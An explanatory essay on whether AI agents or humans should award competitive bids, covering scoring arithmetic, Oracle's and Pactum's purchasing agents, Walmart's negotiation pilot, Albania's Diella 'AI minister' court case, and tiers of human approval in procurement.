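# Should an AI agent or a person decide who wins a competitive bid?

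## How a bid is awarded, and what an AI agent can be authorised to do

In competitive bidding, an organisation invites several suppliers to offer terms for the same contract and then chooses among the offers. This decision, called the award, gives the contract, or part of it, to one bidder and commits the buyer. Employees of the buying company have traditionally made the award, using software to collect and tabulate the bids. Software companies now also sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some of these agents invite the bids, compare them, pick the winner and issue the order.

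A firm that buys an AI agent for awarding bids has to decide how much the agent may do alone. It can give the agent delegated authority, which is advance permission to commit the firm, within stated limits, without anyone approving each award. It can keep a human in the loop, so that no award takes effect until a person approves it. Or it can divide authority between the agent and staff according to the value and risk of the purchase. Comparing these options requires knowing how a competitive purchase works and how much of the decision is made before the award.

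### From request to purchase order

A purchase begins with a requisition, an internal request from whoever needs the goods. The purchasing department turns it into an invitation to suppliers, which states what the company wants and how it will judge bids. After the deadline, the buyer checks the bids against the specification and scores them, and may then negotiate. *How You Award Negotiations*, from the business software maker Oracle, describes a common two-stage process in which evaluators score the technical and commercial sides of each bid and draw up a shortlist, and the shortlisted bidders then make a best and final offer on price. After making the award, the buyer issues a purchase order, which states what the winner must deliver and at what price.

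A buyer can split an award between suppliers. In Oracle's example, a company wants 100 monitors. One supplier offers 75 at $300 each, and another offers 60 at $250 each. The company buys all 60 of the cheaper monitors and the other 40 from the first supplier, for a total of $27,000.

Buying departments rarely have time to put their many small purchases out to bid or negotiate over them. They call these purchases tail spend. Vendors (the companies that sell award agents, not the suppliers who bid) have aimed their first products at tail spend.

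An AI agent's skill at bargaining with one supplier over terms is weak evidence that it can choose well between rival bidders, though discussions of AI in purchasing often treat the two tasks as one. In bargaining, the agent exchanges offers with a supplier that can refuse them, and the buyer can compare the result with its previous terms. An agent that chooses between bidders has to compare unlike things, such as one bid's low price and another's longer warranty, and the losing bidders have no say in its choice.

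Much of the published experience concerns bargaining. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes companies moving through three stages. In the assisted stage, software drafts and flags. In the semi-autonomous stage, it adjusts prices within set limits, and in the last stage it is fully autonomous. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still approves the final agreement. Walmart, which uses negotiation software from Pactum, lets the system settle replenishment terms for some low-margin goods without human approval. These cases mostly involve agreeing terms with a supplier, so they don't show how well software would pick a winner from a field of bids. Some products combine the two tasks, such as *Sourcing Assistant*, which the German software company SAP advertises as a single tool for analysing bids and generating counteroffers.

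### What the scores decide

Many buyers choose between bids by weighted scoring. Suppose a company gives price 60% of the marks and quality 40%. Each bid's price score is the lowest price divided by that bid's price, times 100, so the cheapest bid gets 100. Evaluators read the bids and score their quality out of 100.

| Bid | Price | Price score | Quality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 100.0 | 70 | 88.0 |
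| B | $110,000 | 90.9 | 85 | 88.5 |
| C | $130,000 | 76.9 | 95 | 84.2 |

B wins by half a point, 88.5 to 88. Price counts for 60% of the total and quality for 40%, so B's scores of 90.9 for price and 85 for quality give it 54.5 and 34 points. A gets 60 and 28.

The lead is fragile. If the company had set the weights at 65/35, A would have won by 89.5 to 88.8. A takes the lead once price counts for a little over 62%. At 40/60, C, the most expensive bid, would win by 87.8 to B's 87.4. All three bidders can therefore win under weights that a sensible buyer might defend. The result also depends on the price formula. Some buyers might prefer to deduct one point for each per cent by which a bid exceeds the cheapest, which would leave A and B tied at exactly 88.

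If B's quality score were two points lower, with the weights and formula unchanged, B would fall to 87.7 and A would win. Somebody gave B that quality score after reading its delivery plan, references and warranty terms, and two careful readers could easily differ by more than two points.

The final award is close to arithmetic, so whoever sets the weights and scores the free text makes much of the decision. If a firm's staff set the weights and mark the bids, and its software only adds up the totals and issues the order, the firm has delegated very little, however autonomous the product sounds. A firm that uses a language model to mark the quality sections has delegated a good deal, even if a manager must sign every award, and nobody could tell this from the signature alone.

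### Rules, optimisers and language models

Software can reach an award in several ways, and the differences matter for what a person can check afterwards.

The oldest way is a fixed rule. Oracle's purchasing system has long used one to suggest an award, which a buyer can view and accept. According to Oracle's *Use Automatic Award Recommendation*, the rule uses price and the features of a bid that the system can score automatically, and leaves out quantity discounts and the scores for the buyer's wider requirements. Oracle's *How Requirement Score Is Used During Automatic Award Recommendation for Negotiations?*, a support note last updated in 2023, addresses a user's complaint that a supplier with 100% on requirements always lost to a cheaper one with 0%. Such a rule would pick A from the bids above every time. That may be a poor choice, but it is predictable, and a buyer who knows the rule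 can see why A won.

Optimisation software searches the possible awards for the one that best meets a goal within a set of constraints. This is useful when a purchase has many lines and many bidders. In the monitor example, a buyer who wants security of supply might limit each supplier to half the order. The cheapest permitted split is then 50 and 50, at $27,500, so the buyer can see that the extra security costs $500. The results can still puzzle buyers. For example, SAP's support article *Maximize score optimization scenario selects different supplier than highest total grade* is for customers who ask the software to maximise the score and find that the winner does not have the highest total grade.

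Unlike the two older kinds, language-model agents can read prose. They can extract a price from a badly formatted quotation, summarise a delivery plan or judge whether an offer complies with a written policy. However, they may not always reach the same judgement from the same input, and a fluent explanation of a score may not accurately describe how the model arrived at it.

In practice, one product often mixes these methods. Oracle's *Workflow Agents* (2026) describes agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps and use a language model to reason at particular points. The agent in its purchasing example extracts the data from a supplier's quote, checks the quote against policy, routes it for approval and notifies the supplier. Asking whether "the AI" chose the winner is then too simple, because a fixed rule may have picked the lowest price from a list that a language model extracted from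 email attachments. Oracle also sells a tool for that extraction step. Its *AI Agent* release note describes the Negotiation Surrogate Response Assistant, which turns suppliers' non-standard quote documents into formal responses, subject to human approval.

### Four levels of authority

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before anyone had an AI agent to sell. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For awards, four levels are enough:

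1. Recommendation. The agent ranks the bids or proposes a winner, and a person makes the award.
2. Prior approval. The agent selects the winner, and the award takes effect only when a person approves it.
3. Timed veto. The agent selects the winner, and the award takes effect after a set time unless a person stops it.
4. Award within limits. The agent makes the award alone if the case falls inside limits that the firm has laid down, and otherwise hands it to a person, a step known as escalation.

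Only recommendation and prior approval require a person to act before the bid is awarded. Under a timed veto, the agent's choice goes ahead unless someone objects before the deadline. If the manager responsible is on holiday, the order is placed without anyone having looked at it, whereas under prior approval it would be late.

Recommendation and prior approval can be similar in practice, because good software makes it easy to agree with the agent in both cases. A person who receives a recommendation can still disregard it and award the contract to someone else, whereas an approver typically accepts the agent's choice or sends it back. Oracle's Sourcing Command Center, a screen on which managers oversee their open competitions, shows AI-recommended awards that the manager can apply directly. Oracle's *Watch the new Sourcing Command Center Agentic App in action* advertises that "with a single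 action" the award is final and the contracts are generated.

The best-known scale made for AI agents uses some of the same words differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or meets a condition for which the user has asked to be consulted. The observer has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. In purchasing, an agent at the approver level would award bids itself within set limits and escalate the exceptions. A manager who signs off every award has a much larger role than Feng's approver, but a vendor's claim that its product "keeps a human approver" could describe either arrangement.

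### Oracle's sourcing and award assistants

Two Oracle agents illustrate these levels. The Autonomous Sourcing Assistant runs a competition until bids come in, and the Supplier Negotiation Award Assistant chooses the winner. Oracle supplies both as templates that customers copy, adjust and publish. Oracle added the feature to the release notes for its 26A software update on 12 December 2025 (*Revision History*, 2025). The following February, Oracle (2026) publicly announced the sourcing agent as a way to run competitive bidding for "low-dollar, high-volume purchases".

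Oracle's *AI Agent* release note on the Autonomous Sourcing Assistant is the main account of how a bid is awarded and what an agent can be authorised to do. Oracle's software uses the word "negotiation" for any such competition, including requests for quotation and auctions. Suppliers respond, the event closes and the agent makes the award, with no haggling among the steps in the release note.

The customer first sets the limits of the agent's authority in a policy document, a PDF adapted from Oracle's sample. A table in the document lists the categories of goods that the agent may handle and, for each, how long bidding stays open, the minimum number of bids and the maximum amount for a line (one item on a requisition). A scheduled job reads the document into the system, so whether the agent applies these limits depends partly on whether the file is read correctly. Oracle asks customers to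 leave the sample's headings unchanged and warns that the software may not read scanned pages correctly.

A second job, which Oracle suggests running daily or weekly, finds requisition lines that require competition, belong to an eligible category and meet the amount threshold. The agent turns them into an event, writes a title and synopsis, and uses past data to choose which suppliers to invite. Choosing whom to invite narrows the field before anyone scores a bid, because a supplier that isn't invited is unlikely to win.

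The maximum amount applies to each line, but the agent groups lines from one requisition into a single event when they share the same policy criteria. With a maximum of $5,000 a line, ten lines of $4,000 could become one event worth $40,000. The agent also checks the maximum against the amount on the requisition, before any supplier has quoted a price.

When bidding closes, a third job selects the events that have received at least the minimum number of bids, and the agent awards only those. It either gives the whole event to one bidder or decides line by line, "to achieve optimal pricing". (Oracle calls the first a "sole-source" award, although buyers generally use that term for a purchase without competition.) Oracle mentions no quality score at this point. That may do no harm when the purchase is printer paper, but with bids like the three above, an agent that went by price alone would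 give the contract to A, whatever the evaluators thought of B.

If approvals are turned on, the agent then submits the award for approval. Once a person has approved it, the next run of the job finalises the award and generates the purchasing documents. Oracle advises customers to make the negotiation owner the first approver of both the event and the award "to ensure a human reviews" what the agent has done. The owner is normally the buyer named most often on the requisition lines. If the lines name no buyer, the system uses a default owner whom the administrator has chosen for the whole site, so the reviewer may be someone with no previous connection to the purchase.

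According to Oracle's setup guide, a customer can set approval rules that route an award by its amount, its category or the winning supplier, and can require approval from every member of a group or only from whoever responds first. Oracle's *AI Agent* release note on enhancements to the assistant describes two features added later in 2026. A banner marks events created by the agent, and a rule attribute, "Autonomous Award", lets a firm send every award by the agent to a named person or group. A firm worried about the ten-line requisition could catch it with a rule based on the total award amount.

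Oracle's software clearly allows two of the four levels, recommendation and prior approval. The Command Center and the older fixed-rule suggestion both provide recommendations, and Oracle recommends prior approval for the award assistant.

Oracle's product also appears to let the agent make awards on its own, within limits. Oracle never says this outright, and one passage of the main release note describes approval as though it always happened. But according to Oracle's *Redwood* release note on approval notices, an award needs approval before completion only if the customer has enabled award approvals. With that setting off, the documented process has no later point at which a person must agree to the award. A firm that wants to keep approvals for its human buyers may still be able to have the agent's awards approved automatically, judging by the title of a note on Oracle's support site,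 *How to Setup Automatically Approve Negotiation Award Approval?* The remaining limits are those in the policy document. The customer sets them and decides whether anyone reviews the result.

The release notes describe no timed veto, but a customer with some technical skill might build one. Oracle's agent-building toolkit includes an approval step that pauses an agent and emails a reviewer. Oracle's *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* explains that the workflow resumes when the reviewer responds or when a time limit in minutes, hours or days runs out. If the customer arranged for the award to go ahead when time ran out, a reviewer's failure to respond would count as approval.

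Oracle promotes more autonomy in its marketing than in its manuals. A blog post on the 26A update introduced the sourcing assistant under the heading "Set It and (Literally) Forget It", while the release note for the same assistant includes instructions for ensuring that a human reviews its awards. Customers seem to be at an earlier stage than either text implies. On Oracle's *Sourcing* forum, one team testing the product reported that the agent had left an event in draft and that an award was stuck in progress. Another found that the assistant had stopped creating events after a software upgrade.

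## The case for letting the agent make the award

The case for letting an agent make the award rests on capacity and impartiality, and does not require software to judge bids better than an experienced buyer. The capacity argument is that large companies have far more suppliers than their staff can deal with, so an agent that works without approvals mostly takes on work that nobody was doing. Companies have been testing this argument for several years, most visibly at Walmart. The impartiality argument is that a program has no relatives among the bidders and cannot benefit from a bribe. Its boldest test came in Albania, where the government promised in 2025 to hand decisions on public tenders to an AI system.

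### The suppliers nobody has time for

*Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a 2023 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a large company typically spends about 80% of its purchasing budget with 20% of its suppliers and negotiates only with them, while the others usually get a standard contract with no room for discussion. It was written by researchers who had spent three years studying automated purchasing at dozens of organisations.

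Companies that sell negotiating software also start from buyers' lack of time. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, quotes an estimate by Martin Rand, a co-founder of Pactum, that the average Fortune 500 company has $240 million tied up in inefficient small deals that its staff cannot renegotiate. Rand was selling the remedy, so the figure deserves some caution, but the complaint is common enough. Kaspar Korjus, Pactum's chief executive, told Procurement Magazine (2026) that buyers have no time for most of their suppliers because they are rightly busy with the important ones.

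If that is right, an agent handling tail spend should be compared with a contract that nobody has looked at since it was signed, rather than with a skilled human negotiator, as is usual. An agent that wins even a mediocre discount improves on that contract. Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) says the software "fills the gap where human capacity ends".

Supporters also argue against requiring a buyer to approve each deal. Pactum advertises up to 10,000 negotiations at once and a fastest deal of 87 seconds. If a buyer must approve every deal, the number a company can close again depends on how many buyers it has, which was the original problem. Supporters therefore want the purchasing team to exercise control beforehand, by setting price thresholds, the range of acceptable terms and the policies for each category. Pactum says buyers keep full authority over strategy because the agent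 only carries out a strategy they have already chosen.

### Walmart's negotiating bot

Pactum's software works from preferences that the customer supplies in advance. As Kahn describes it, Pactum's negotiation experts ask the customer what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade for others, and what it will not accept. A chatbot then asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences, and the software looks for the combination of terms that is worth most to the customer and still gives the supplier a satisfactory deal. For example, a customer that can normally end a contract at any time might offer 60 days' written notice in return for a lower price.

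The best-known test of this software was a three-month pilot at Walmart's Canadian business. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (*Harvard Business Review*, November 2022) gave the results, and *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (Talking Logistics, 2023) reports them at length. The pilot involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and Walmart's finance, treasury and legal staff. It covered goods and services that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services, bought from small suppliers on standard terms.

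Walmart hoped the bot would reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers. It reached agreement with 64%, after an average of 11 days. That would be 64 agreements if the base was the 100 suppliers invited, as Talking Logistics reports, or 57 if it was the 89 suppliers in the pilot. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending concerned and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. By the time the article appeared, Walmart was also using the bot for other kinds of purchase, including transport rates and some goods for resale, and the rate of agreement had risen to 68% of suppliers approached.

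The reported results include no comparison with human buyers working through a similar group of suppliers. The capacity argument doesn't need one, because these suppliers would otherwise have kept their old terms. A bigger problem is that Michael DeWitt, Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, co-wrote the article, so it is partly a customer's account of its own project.

The reported savings also vary widely by source. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* (2023) repeats Pactum's figure of 3% for Walmart. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, an undated page, gives a range for all its customers.

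| Account | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | Gain in profitability per deal for a large customer such as Walmart, according to Rand | 2.8–6.8% |
| Talking Logistics | Saving on the spending negotiated in Walmart's pilot | 1.5% |
| Fox Business | Walmart's average saving, according to Pactum | 3% |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Average savings from Walmart's bot after it spread to more countries and larger suppliers | 7–10% |
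| Pactum | Typical cost reduction across customers | 1–7% |

Some of the spread is probably real. A firm that moves from shopping carts to larger contracts may find more to save, and "profitability" can include the value of paying later. But none of these accounts includes the company's method for estimating what it would have paid without the bot, and a saving of 1.5% could easily come from choosing a different baseline. The pilot's figure, which is also the lowest point estimate, is the most useful of the five because it covers a specific group of suppliers over a specific period.

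Supporters also cite suppliers' preference for the bot. Fox Business, drawing on a Bloomberg story, reported that about 75% preferred it to a human negotiator. Pactum's customer page gives 82% for a Walmart campaign to standardise payment terms, and its April 2026 article gives 85%. (The customer page also gives 80% for Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, but that is the share of suppliers who engaged with the bot.) All the preference figures come from Walmart or Pactum. According to Gizmodo, three out of four suppliers told Walmart that they preferred the AI. A small supplier has reason to answer favourably when its largest customer asks about a new system.

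It is also unclear what the suppliers were comparing the bot with. Most of the small suppliers were negotiating with Walmart for the first time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. They may have preferred negotiating with a machine to not negotiating at all, which would support the capacity argument but be little evidence of whether people like dealing with machines. In follow-up surveys, 67% found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Darren Carithers, a Walmart executive, was more reserved. He compared the bot to self-checkout, which some shoppers love while others want a person at the till.

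### From better terms to choosing a winner

The capacity argument is weaker for awards than for renegotiating contracts with existing suppliers, as Walmart's bot did. It is fair to ask only that the bot do better than nothing, because if it bargains badly or the talks fail, the company usually keeps roughly the terms it had, from a supplier it knows can deliver. If an agent awards a contract to the wrong bidder, the company may get late deliveries or broken equipment and end up worse off than if nobody had invited bids.

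Better evidence on awards comes from an older technology, the electronic auction, in which suppliers bid against one another online. Walmart's managers first say how much price, quality, service, security and other factors matter to them, and buyers turn these priorities into a scorecard. Walmart then checks which suppliers are capable of the work and gives each a starting rank. During the auction, suppliers can see their rank and improve it by cutting their price. Walmart has had as many as 150 suppliers in one auction, going through several rounds in about two hours.

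In MIT Sloan Management Review's study, Maersk, Walmart and the Scottish biscuit maker Walker's Shortbread all follow what the article calls a golden rule: whoever wins the event gets the business, and nobody negotiates afterwards. The rule exists mainly to reassure new bidders. Managers tend to prefer their current supplier because switching means work and risk, and new bidders suspect they were invited only to frighten the incumbent into a discount. They would be right if a manager could overturn the result once the incumbent offered a better price.

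This is the best model that supporters of delegated awards have, although its software does little more than rank and tally. People make the difficult judgements about quality before the bidding starts, when they do not yet know who will win. A discretionary approval at the end gives someone a chance to go back on the rules. Maersk says it has saved 7% to 8% over manual negotiation, on about $1 billion of spending a year through various automated methods, and Walmart's international business claims 5% or more on over $7 billion. However, buyers at both companies could choose which purchases to put through the system, and they presumably chose those with plenty of bidders and a clear specification, so the results may not carry over to the rest.

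Language-model agents are starting to do similar work. Pactum sells one agent that runs a request for quotations and negotiates the final terms. Another takes the bids from a closed competition and bargains with every shortlisted supplier "before you award", according to Pactum's product page, which implies that the customer still makes the award. Bargaining after the bids are in would break the auction companies' golden rule, although bargaining with everyone on the shortlist is fairer than giving the incumbent a last chance.

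Pactum also claimed in 2026 that more than 50 companies run $55 billion of spending through its software. It said Honeywell alone has completed over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%, and that SUEZ, a water and waste company, cut requisition processing time by 90%. These are selected successes on a sales page. Honeywell's total is a quarter of the 10,000 negotiations that the software can supposedly run at once, so at least one prominent customer has used only a small part of the capacity on offer. In the trade paper DIGITIMES Asia, Pactum describes its agents as completing defined purchasing actions independently "within governance limits", with a focus on tail spend. Its customer page adds that the customer's team sets "the strategy, the limits and the approvals", so the company itself assumes that some approvals will remain.

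### What approvals would cost

A rough estimate can test the claim that approvals bring back the bottleneck. Suppose a buyer needs ten minutes to look over a finished deal and costs the company $60 an hour. Each approval then costs $10. For 2,000 deals, the number Pactum says Walmart's bot handled at once, approvals would take about 333 hours, or a little over eight weeks for one person.

If each contract is worth $10,000 a year, about the size of the smallest deals at one American cable distributor in MIT Sloan Management Review's study, a 3% saving is $300. The approval costs a thirtieth of that saving, or a fifteenth of the saving at the pilot's 1.5%. Even an hour of checking, at $60, would leave most of the $300. Pactum's charges were far higher, at least in 2021, when one of its pricing plans included a fee of $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation, on top of the annual licence.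 At a 3% saving, a contract had to be worth at least $20,000 a year to cover the lowest of those fees within the year.

So limited staff time is a much stronger argument against having people negotiate every small deal than against having them approve each one. Approval still causes delay. If a single buyer works through the 2,000 deals in order, the last supplier waits eight weeks for an answer that the agent could have given in minutes, though ten people sharing the work would finish in less than a week. A second problem is harder to put in dollars. Comparing rival bids takes more thought than checking a discount, and a company that allows ten minutes for it may get little more than a signature. A later section looks at what reviewers catch.

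People also disagree about whether small purchases are the right ones to hand to an agent. IBISWorld's *From Automation to Autonomy* argues that tail spend needs human judgement more than most purchasing does, because it is irregular and often peculiar to one part of the business. Somebody has to work out whether two similar-looking requests belong together, or why a supplier relationship looks odd, and errors by language models make the need greater. Pactum's supporters could fairly answer that nobody exercises this judgement now. That answer works better for bargaining, where missing an oddity does little harm, than for awards, where the agent has to decide something the company had previously left alone.

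The answer also gets weaker as the software spreads. According to Procurement Magazine, Pactum's platform now goes beyond tail spend, and Walmart's bot has already reached mid-sized suppliers. Some of those suppliers presumably used to deal with a human buyer. Once an agent replaces that buyer, the agent's supporters can no longer compare it with having no buyer at all.

### Dinners, golf and incumbents

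The argument from impartiality would apply even if buyers had unlimited time, so it does not have this weakness. A buyer may favour a friend, a former employer, or just the salesman who returns calls. Kahn lists it as a drawback of the software that a supplier cannot get a better deal by taking the purchasing manager to dinner or golf, but the owners of the buying company would probably consider that a benefit.

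Pactum's *5 Reasons Why Suppliers Prefer Negotiating with AI* (2026) promises a process "free from bias". Relationship history, a negotiator's confidence and the tone of a conversation can affect what a human buyer agrees to. Pactum says its agents instead judge every supplier by the same commercial criteria and within the same limits.

"Relationship history" can include both bribes and a supplier's ten-year record of on-time delivery, but only the delivery record helps a buyer judge the bid. Software that ignores this history altogether would be fairer to newcomers but would sometimes choose worse bids, while software that uses delivery records brings back part of the incumbent's advantage. The makers of a scorecard have to decide how much that advantage should count, and reasonable people will disagree.

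Suppliers judged by the same criteria may still get different terms. Rand told Kahn that the system tries different tactics and improves with each negotiation, so a supplier in December may face a more effective system than one in January did. The software also works for the buyer, so although it may be even-handed between suppliers, it tries to get as much as it can from each.

The appeal of an AI agent that cannot take a bribe is greatest in public purchasing, where favouritism wastes taxpayers' money and may harm every honest firm in the country. A private company that tolerates favouritism mostly wastes its own money.

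### Albania's AI minister

AKSHI, the Albanian government's information technology agency, built Diella. The chatbot started work on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, according to the government profile quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents issued through the site carried its digital seal.

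In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI, as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement. He promised to move decisions on tenders from the ministries to Diella, step by step, as a cure for corruption in public contracts. He was making the impartiality argument, that if officials sell contracts, they should no longer decide who wins them.

Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September, appointed Rama as prime minister and named his cabinet. They made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence, but neither appointed Diella to any post. Rama later said that final decisions on tenders had not been delegated to the system.

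In December 2025 the head and deputy head of AKSHI were under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. There was no verdict yet, and the allegation did not show that anyone had tampered with Diella. But it raised doubts about the impartiality argument, because the two officials ran the agency that had built the supposedly incorruptible minister.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry and giving the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any statute. They also argued that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

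Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the challenge to Diella's appointment without deciding whether a government may have an AI minister. The members of parliament had asked for abstract review, in which a court examines a general rule without waiting for a particular dispute. The judges held that the challenged passages were not general rules because they were addressed to one person, the prime minister. A claim that the president had taken other institutions' powers might have raised a dispute between state bodies. But Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that the court found one fifth of the deputies could not bring such a dispute without showing that someone had infringed a power of their own. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026)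 adds that the case concerned no actual office-holder whose eligibility the court could review.

The opposition had complained to the court that Diella lacked the qualities the constitution demands of a minister. The court's majority answered, in passages quoted by *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), an Albanian news report, that the virtual minister is a computer program that has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), another Albanian report, they thought that a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image. The majority and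 the dissenters therefore agreed that Diella could not hold the office, but disagreed about whether anyone had given it the office.

The court was blunter about accountability. It said that public powers belong to the bodies and officials named in the constitution and the law, and that using a technical tool cannot create, enlarge, transfer or replace those powers. The official or body that holds the power is always responsible for anything done through an AI system and cannot use the technology as an excuse. The court also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight, protection against discrimination and biased algorithms, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

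If these remarks are binding, they would leave little of the promise of September 2025. But the court dismissed the request without examining its merits, so it did not need them to decide the case. One judge agreed with the result but wrote separately that the individual character of the decrees was enough reason to dismiss the request, and objected that his colleagues had addressed questions nobody had asked. A future court may give the remarks less weight than a ruling on a real tender. The court also did not say that a person must approve each award, which is a question of procurement law that the next section covers.

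Diella has probably never awarded a tender, though the public evidence does not settle it. The court describes the system as an instrument for processing procurement data faster and more efficiently, with the aim of preventing unlawful conduct, and says it cannot act independently. The government's profile, as quoted by Java News, credits Diella with interactions and sealed documents, and gives its mission as making services more accessible, digitising paperwork and bringing AI into important sectors. It does not mention awarding contracts. Together with Rama's statement that final decisions were not delegated, this suggests that Diella is an assistant with a minister's title. Officials may still have followed its output on some tender without saying so, in which case it would be hard to say who had decided. Either way, Diella provides no evidence that AI makes cleaner awards, since nobody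 has published an award it made that could be compared with one made by an official.

### Moving the favouritism upstream

Even if Diella had awarded a thousand contracts, a critic could object that corruption had only moved to an earlier stage, because a dishonest official can decide the winner without making the award. In the earlier example of three bids, an official who wanted A to win could raise the weight of price from 60% to 65% before the bidding opened. He could also write a specification that only A's product meets, or leave B off the list of firms invited. The agent would then apply the rigged criteria impartially, and A would still win.

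Software could make corruption worse in one respect. A bribed evaluator marks only one set of bids, and a colleague may notice, but someone who gets a favourable rule into a system that every ministry uses influences all of their tenders at once. The winners can then cite the system's output as evidence that the process was fair.

Supporters reply that code and logs can be inspected, whereas a person's motives cannot. If the system keeps the bids as they arrived, the criteria and the date each was set, the software version and every score, an auditor could rerun the competition with the bidders' names swapped. The same bid should win under either name, and if it doesn't, something is wrong. Nobody can run this test on a human evaluator, who would remember the bids and know that the auditor was watching. With a language model, the auditor would have to repeat the test many times and would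 need the version used for the award.

Such an audit is good at finding favouritism inside the program but much less good at finding it in the criteria. The log may show that an official set the weight of price at 65% on a certain date, but 65% is a reasonable weight, and the log will not record a private conversation in which somebody suggested it. An investigator still needs bank records and witnesses for that. Software may help by showing exactly which official made the change and when, or by revealing that the same office shifts the weights every time a particular firm bids.

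All of this depends on someone independent having access to the agent's reasoning. Pactum promises its customers a full view of the reasoning behind every negotiation, which lets the buying company check the agent but doesn't give a losing supplier any access. A state that wants its citizens to trust an AI system needs to provide more access than that.

Albania has not yet done much to make Diella auditable. The quoted parts of the government's profile of Diella and the press reports of the court's decision include no scoring criteria, code or tender logs. If Diella has only ever assisted, there may be no log of awards to publish, but then the claim that an agent's awards can be audited has not been tested either. In December 2025 KShH and SCiDEV (2025), an Albanian human rights organisation and a research centre, found that the country's existing instruments on AI offered technical guidance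 without clear legal duties and provided no mechanism for oversight, accountability or assessing the effect on human rights. The official AI methodology was not binding, and the national strategy was still a draft.

A draft law on artificial intelligence followed in 2026, and the public could comment on it from 29 May to 26 June. AKSHI's *MODELI PËR DOKUMENTIN KONSULTATIV* (2026) shows that AKSHI invited and collected the comments. AKSHI was an unfortunate choice to run a consultation on rules for systems like Diella, because it had built Diella and its leaders had been under suspicion of rigging tenders six months earlier. Still, an agency that builds a government's software may well know most about how to regulate it.

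## The case for a person making every award

Albania's Constitutional Court did not decide whether a person must approve each public contract, and few writers on commercial purchasing think a person must approve every private one. Revilla and Saenz come close to that view in an article on the website of MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics. They describe semi-autonomous negotiation, in which people keep control of "critical decisions", and think it works well in regulated industries such as energy and insurance. But one of their examples of a critical decision is approving price constraints, which a manager can do before the bargaining starts. They also accept full autonomy at a later stage, as at Walmart.

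Maersk's practice is also a limited precedent. An expert approves the final agreement, but some of the software's bargaining is over freight under existing agreements. In those cases, the expert checks terms rather than choosing between rivals. In Maersk's auctions, the golden rule commits the company to whoever wins.

Firmer support comes from people who work on government contracts. Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, a paper for the US Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium, propose four tiers of oversight for AI in federal purchasing:

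- Tier 0: AI may draft or retrieve documents but may not recommend a decision, for example on whether a firm is eligible.
- Tier 1: AI may make a recommendation, but a person must review the rationale and approve it before anyone uses it.
- Tier 2: AI may carry out limited tasks, such as compliance checks, while people monitor it and can step in.
- Tier 3: AI may do formatting, routing and similar chores with little oversight.

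Any use of AI in judging bids needs human approval under this scheme. A timed veto would not be enough, because a reviewer's silence is not approval. The paper lists compliance checks under the lighter supervision of Tier 2, but it also requires approval for any use that could influence eligibility. An automated compliance check could do so, since wrongly reporting a missing document could disqualify a bidder.

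### Facts that nobody scored

A buyer may know things about a bidder that aren't on any scoring sheet. In the earlier example, B beat A by about half a point, but the two would have tied if B had asked $111,111 instead of $110,000. Any fact that lowers the value of B's bid to the buyer by more than about $1,100 should therefore change the result.

Suppose the company already buys everything else of this kind from B, and choosing A would keep a second supplier in business. If B has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would cost the company $100,000 without a second supplier but $40,000 with one, having the second supplier is worth $3,000 a year. The buyer may also have heard last week that B's best engineers had left.

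Supporters of delegation reply that the firm can write such facts into the criteria. It can limit each supplier's share of the work, or tell the agent to escalate when a bidder has an open dispute or a run of late deliveries. These rules cover only what somebody thought of in advance, so they would miss the engineers, though a reviewer in a central purchasing office may not have heard about them either. A firm that wants to use such knowledge needs someone to sign each award and a way for whoever has the knowledge to stop it.

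Public buyers are often not allowed to use facts that the tender did not list. *Comparative review of breaches of public procurement principles in Albania* (Spahiu, 2026) cites two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *Succhi di Frutta*, the court held that any departure from the announced criteria breaches equal treatment. In *Pippo Pizzo*, it held that a buyer cannot exclude a bidder on grounds the buyer did not state clearly beforehand.

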